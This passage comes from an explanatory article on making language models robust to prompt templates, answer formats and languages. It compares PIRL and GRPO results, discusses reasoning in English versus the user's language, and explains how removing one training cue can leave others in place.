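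The three-level reward gives wrong and missing answers different scores, while an ordinary pass-or-fail grader scores them the same. The format is still just as important. In the chair problem, the wrong answer 1,100 would receive about 0 if boxed, while the correct answer 1,200 would receive about −1 without the box. The reward trains the model to follow whatever format the prompt requests, and it relies on the five templates to vary those requests.

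The consistency penalty compares the model's predictions for each next token. If $p_t$ are its probabilities under the original instruction and $q_t$ those under the altered one, the penalty for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k q_t(k)\,\ln\frac{q_t(k)}{p_t(k)}$$

The inner sum runs over all possible tokens $k$ and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a model assigns the right token a probability of 90% under the original instruction and 60% under the altered one, with the rest on a single wrong token, that position contributes 0.31.

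Tang and colleagues tested two models on seven sets of questions about images, first with the template used in training and then with other templates that had the same meaning. The table gives averages over the seven sets.

| Model | Training | Training template | Other templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.0 |
| | GRPO, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% | −2.9 |
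| | GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% | −1.1 |
| | PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 55.4% | 55.8% | +0.3 |
| | GRPO, one template | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.3 |
| | GRPO, five templates | 57.0% | 56.1% | −0.9 |
| | PIRL | 58.4% | 57.8% | −0.5 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five-template GRPO removed more than half of the drop, and PIRL removed nearly all of it. PIRL also had the highest scores with the other templates. But it did worse on GMAI, a set of medical questions, where both models lost 2.7 points under PIRL and 1.3 under five-template GRPO.

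Tang and colleagues removed parts of PIRL and retested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of exam questions. The average change was −2.3 points with plain GRPO, 0.0 with five templates and the three-level reward, and +0.6 with the full method. In the main experiment, GRPO with five templates averaged −0.6 on the same sets. The researchers treat differences of less than 1.5 points as inconclusive, so these results don't establish that the three-level reward or the altered instructions add anything beyond the effect of several templates.

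A developer should probably start with several templates, which take little effort to write. The full method also requires searching for a harmful variation and running the model on it at each update. Varied prompts helped in the inoculation experiments too.

### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

Developers can also accept that a model reasons best in English and let it do so. The effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task. Reasoning in the language of the question lowered the German-trained model's accuracy but made no measurable difference to the Greek model's.

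A more drastic option is to have the model translate the question into English before solving it. Sutawika and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model.

| Test | Original question | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (MGSM) | 66.4% | 66.2% |
| Competition maths | 52.1% | 60.1% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 56.8% | 48.1% |
| Exam questions (Global MMLU Lite) | 48.2% | 53.7% |

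Translating the questions raised the average by only about a point. It helped most with hard mathematics and hurt reading comprehension, where the answer may depend on a detail that a weak translation loses. SP3F averaged 61.9% on these tests without translation, compared with 57.0% for the translated questions. However, SP3F had trained on mathematics with boxed answers, so the language of its reasoning was not its only advantage.

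English traces are also less useful to people who don't read English. Zhang, Liang and colleagues argue in *Think Natively* that when a model doesn't keep to the user's language, its reasoning is harder to interpret and the model is worse to use. A Danish pupil who gets the wrong price for 48 chairs may want to see whether the model misread *stykket* or multiplied incorrectly.

When the reasoning is long, translating the question and reasoning in English usually takes fewer tokens than reasoning in the original language, because tokenizers tend to split other languages into more pieces. As a hypothetical example, suppose a question takes 100 tokens in English, the reasoning takes 1,000, and Danish needs 30% more tokens for the same text. Reasoning in Danish takes 1,300 tokens, while translating the question and reasoning in English takes 1,100. If the English reasoning takes only 200 tokens,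 reasoning in Danish uses fewer, at 260 against 300. A model that can read the Danish question and reason directly in English needs no tokens for translation. The balance will vary with the tokenizer and the language.

The language of a question can also indicate what the user wants. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of an ambiguous question about literature, which a model answers with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The paper describes such adaptation as generally desirable, but as a failure when the user has been identified as British. Translating everything into English can prevent useful adaptation, so a Spanish user who hasn't mentioned a nationality may get Shakespeare. It can also make factual answers worse, since English wasn't always the best language for recalling a fact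 in the tests by Diskind and colleagues.

Training for consistency may push a model towards English even when the training nominally treats all languages alike. Von Rad and colleagues looked for the 1% of neurons in OLMo 2 that responded most selectively to one language. After their GRPO training, the number assigned to English rose from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number for Swahili fell from 337 to 232. This is only a hint that the model relied more on English, because the researchers didn't test what these neurons do, and their selection method always picks the same share of neurons, so a rise for one language means a fall for others.

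Reasoning in English and answering in the user's language seems a sensible default for arithmetic, which loses little meaning in translation. There is a stronger case for reasoning in the user's language when someone needs to check the reasoning, or when the question concerns local law, customs or literature.

### Removing one cue can leave others

A correction aimed at one cue may do nothing about the rest, as the *PolyFact* experiments show. All the training questions came in 12 languages, so no single language always accompanied the task, but every question had answer options. DCO raised Qwen2.5's multiple-choice score by 5.2 points but slightly lowered its score without options, so the model gained little that it could use outside the training format.

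Tang and colleagues found something similar with a second, harsher test that altered the questions and images, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones or changing a document's layout. Some of these changes made the task harder for every model, so the clearest evidence comes from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, because the untrained models did slightly better on its altered version.

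| Change in score on VQA-RAD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: new templates | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: altered questions | Qwen3-VL-8B: new templates | Qwen3-VL-8B: altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| GRPO, one template | −2.3 | −12.1 | −1.1 | −12.3 |
| GRPO, five templates | −1.3 | −9.1 | −1.3 | −9.2 |
| PIRL | +0.8 | −7.3 | +0.8 | −7.6 |

PIRL eliminated the loss from new templates but only about 40% of the loss from altered questions. The trained models must have depended on something else that the alterations changed, but the test doesn't show what it was. Part of the loss could also come from answers that the grader failed to recognise.

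Some corrections keep a cue in place by design. SP3F rewards a boxed answer in all 18 languages. Faisal and colleagues give zero reward to any response without the required structure, however good its reasoning. Every security question in Park and colleagues' data had a blank and nine options, and they added the general problems partly to keep the model from overfitting to that format.

A correction can also replace one cue with another. Training on the language-matched pairs in the Greek study taught models to reason in the language of the question, but often left them unable to follow an instruction to use another language.

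Varying several features independently should work better than varying them one at a time. If all the Danish problems ask for a sentence and all the English ones for a box, a model can still link each format to a language. With 14 languages, five templates and three answer formats, there are 210 combinations. A developer doesn't need to cover them all equally and can draw one at random for each problem. The developer could also leave some combinations out of training, such as Danish with a box, to test whether the model has learned to handle the features separately. This method still covers only the cues the developer thought of, because the identification argument applies to any feature that never varied.
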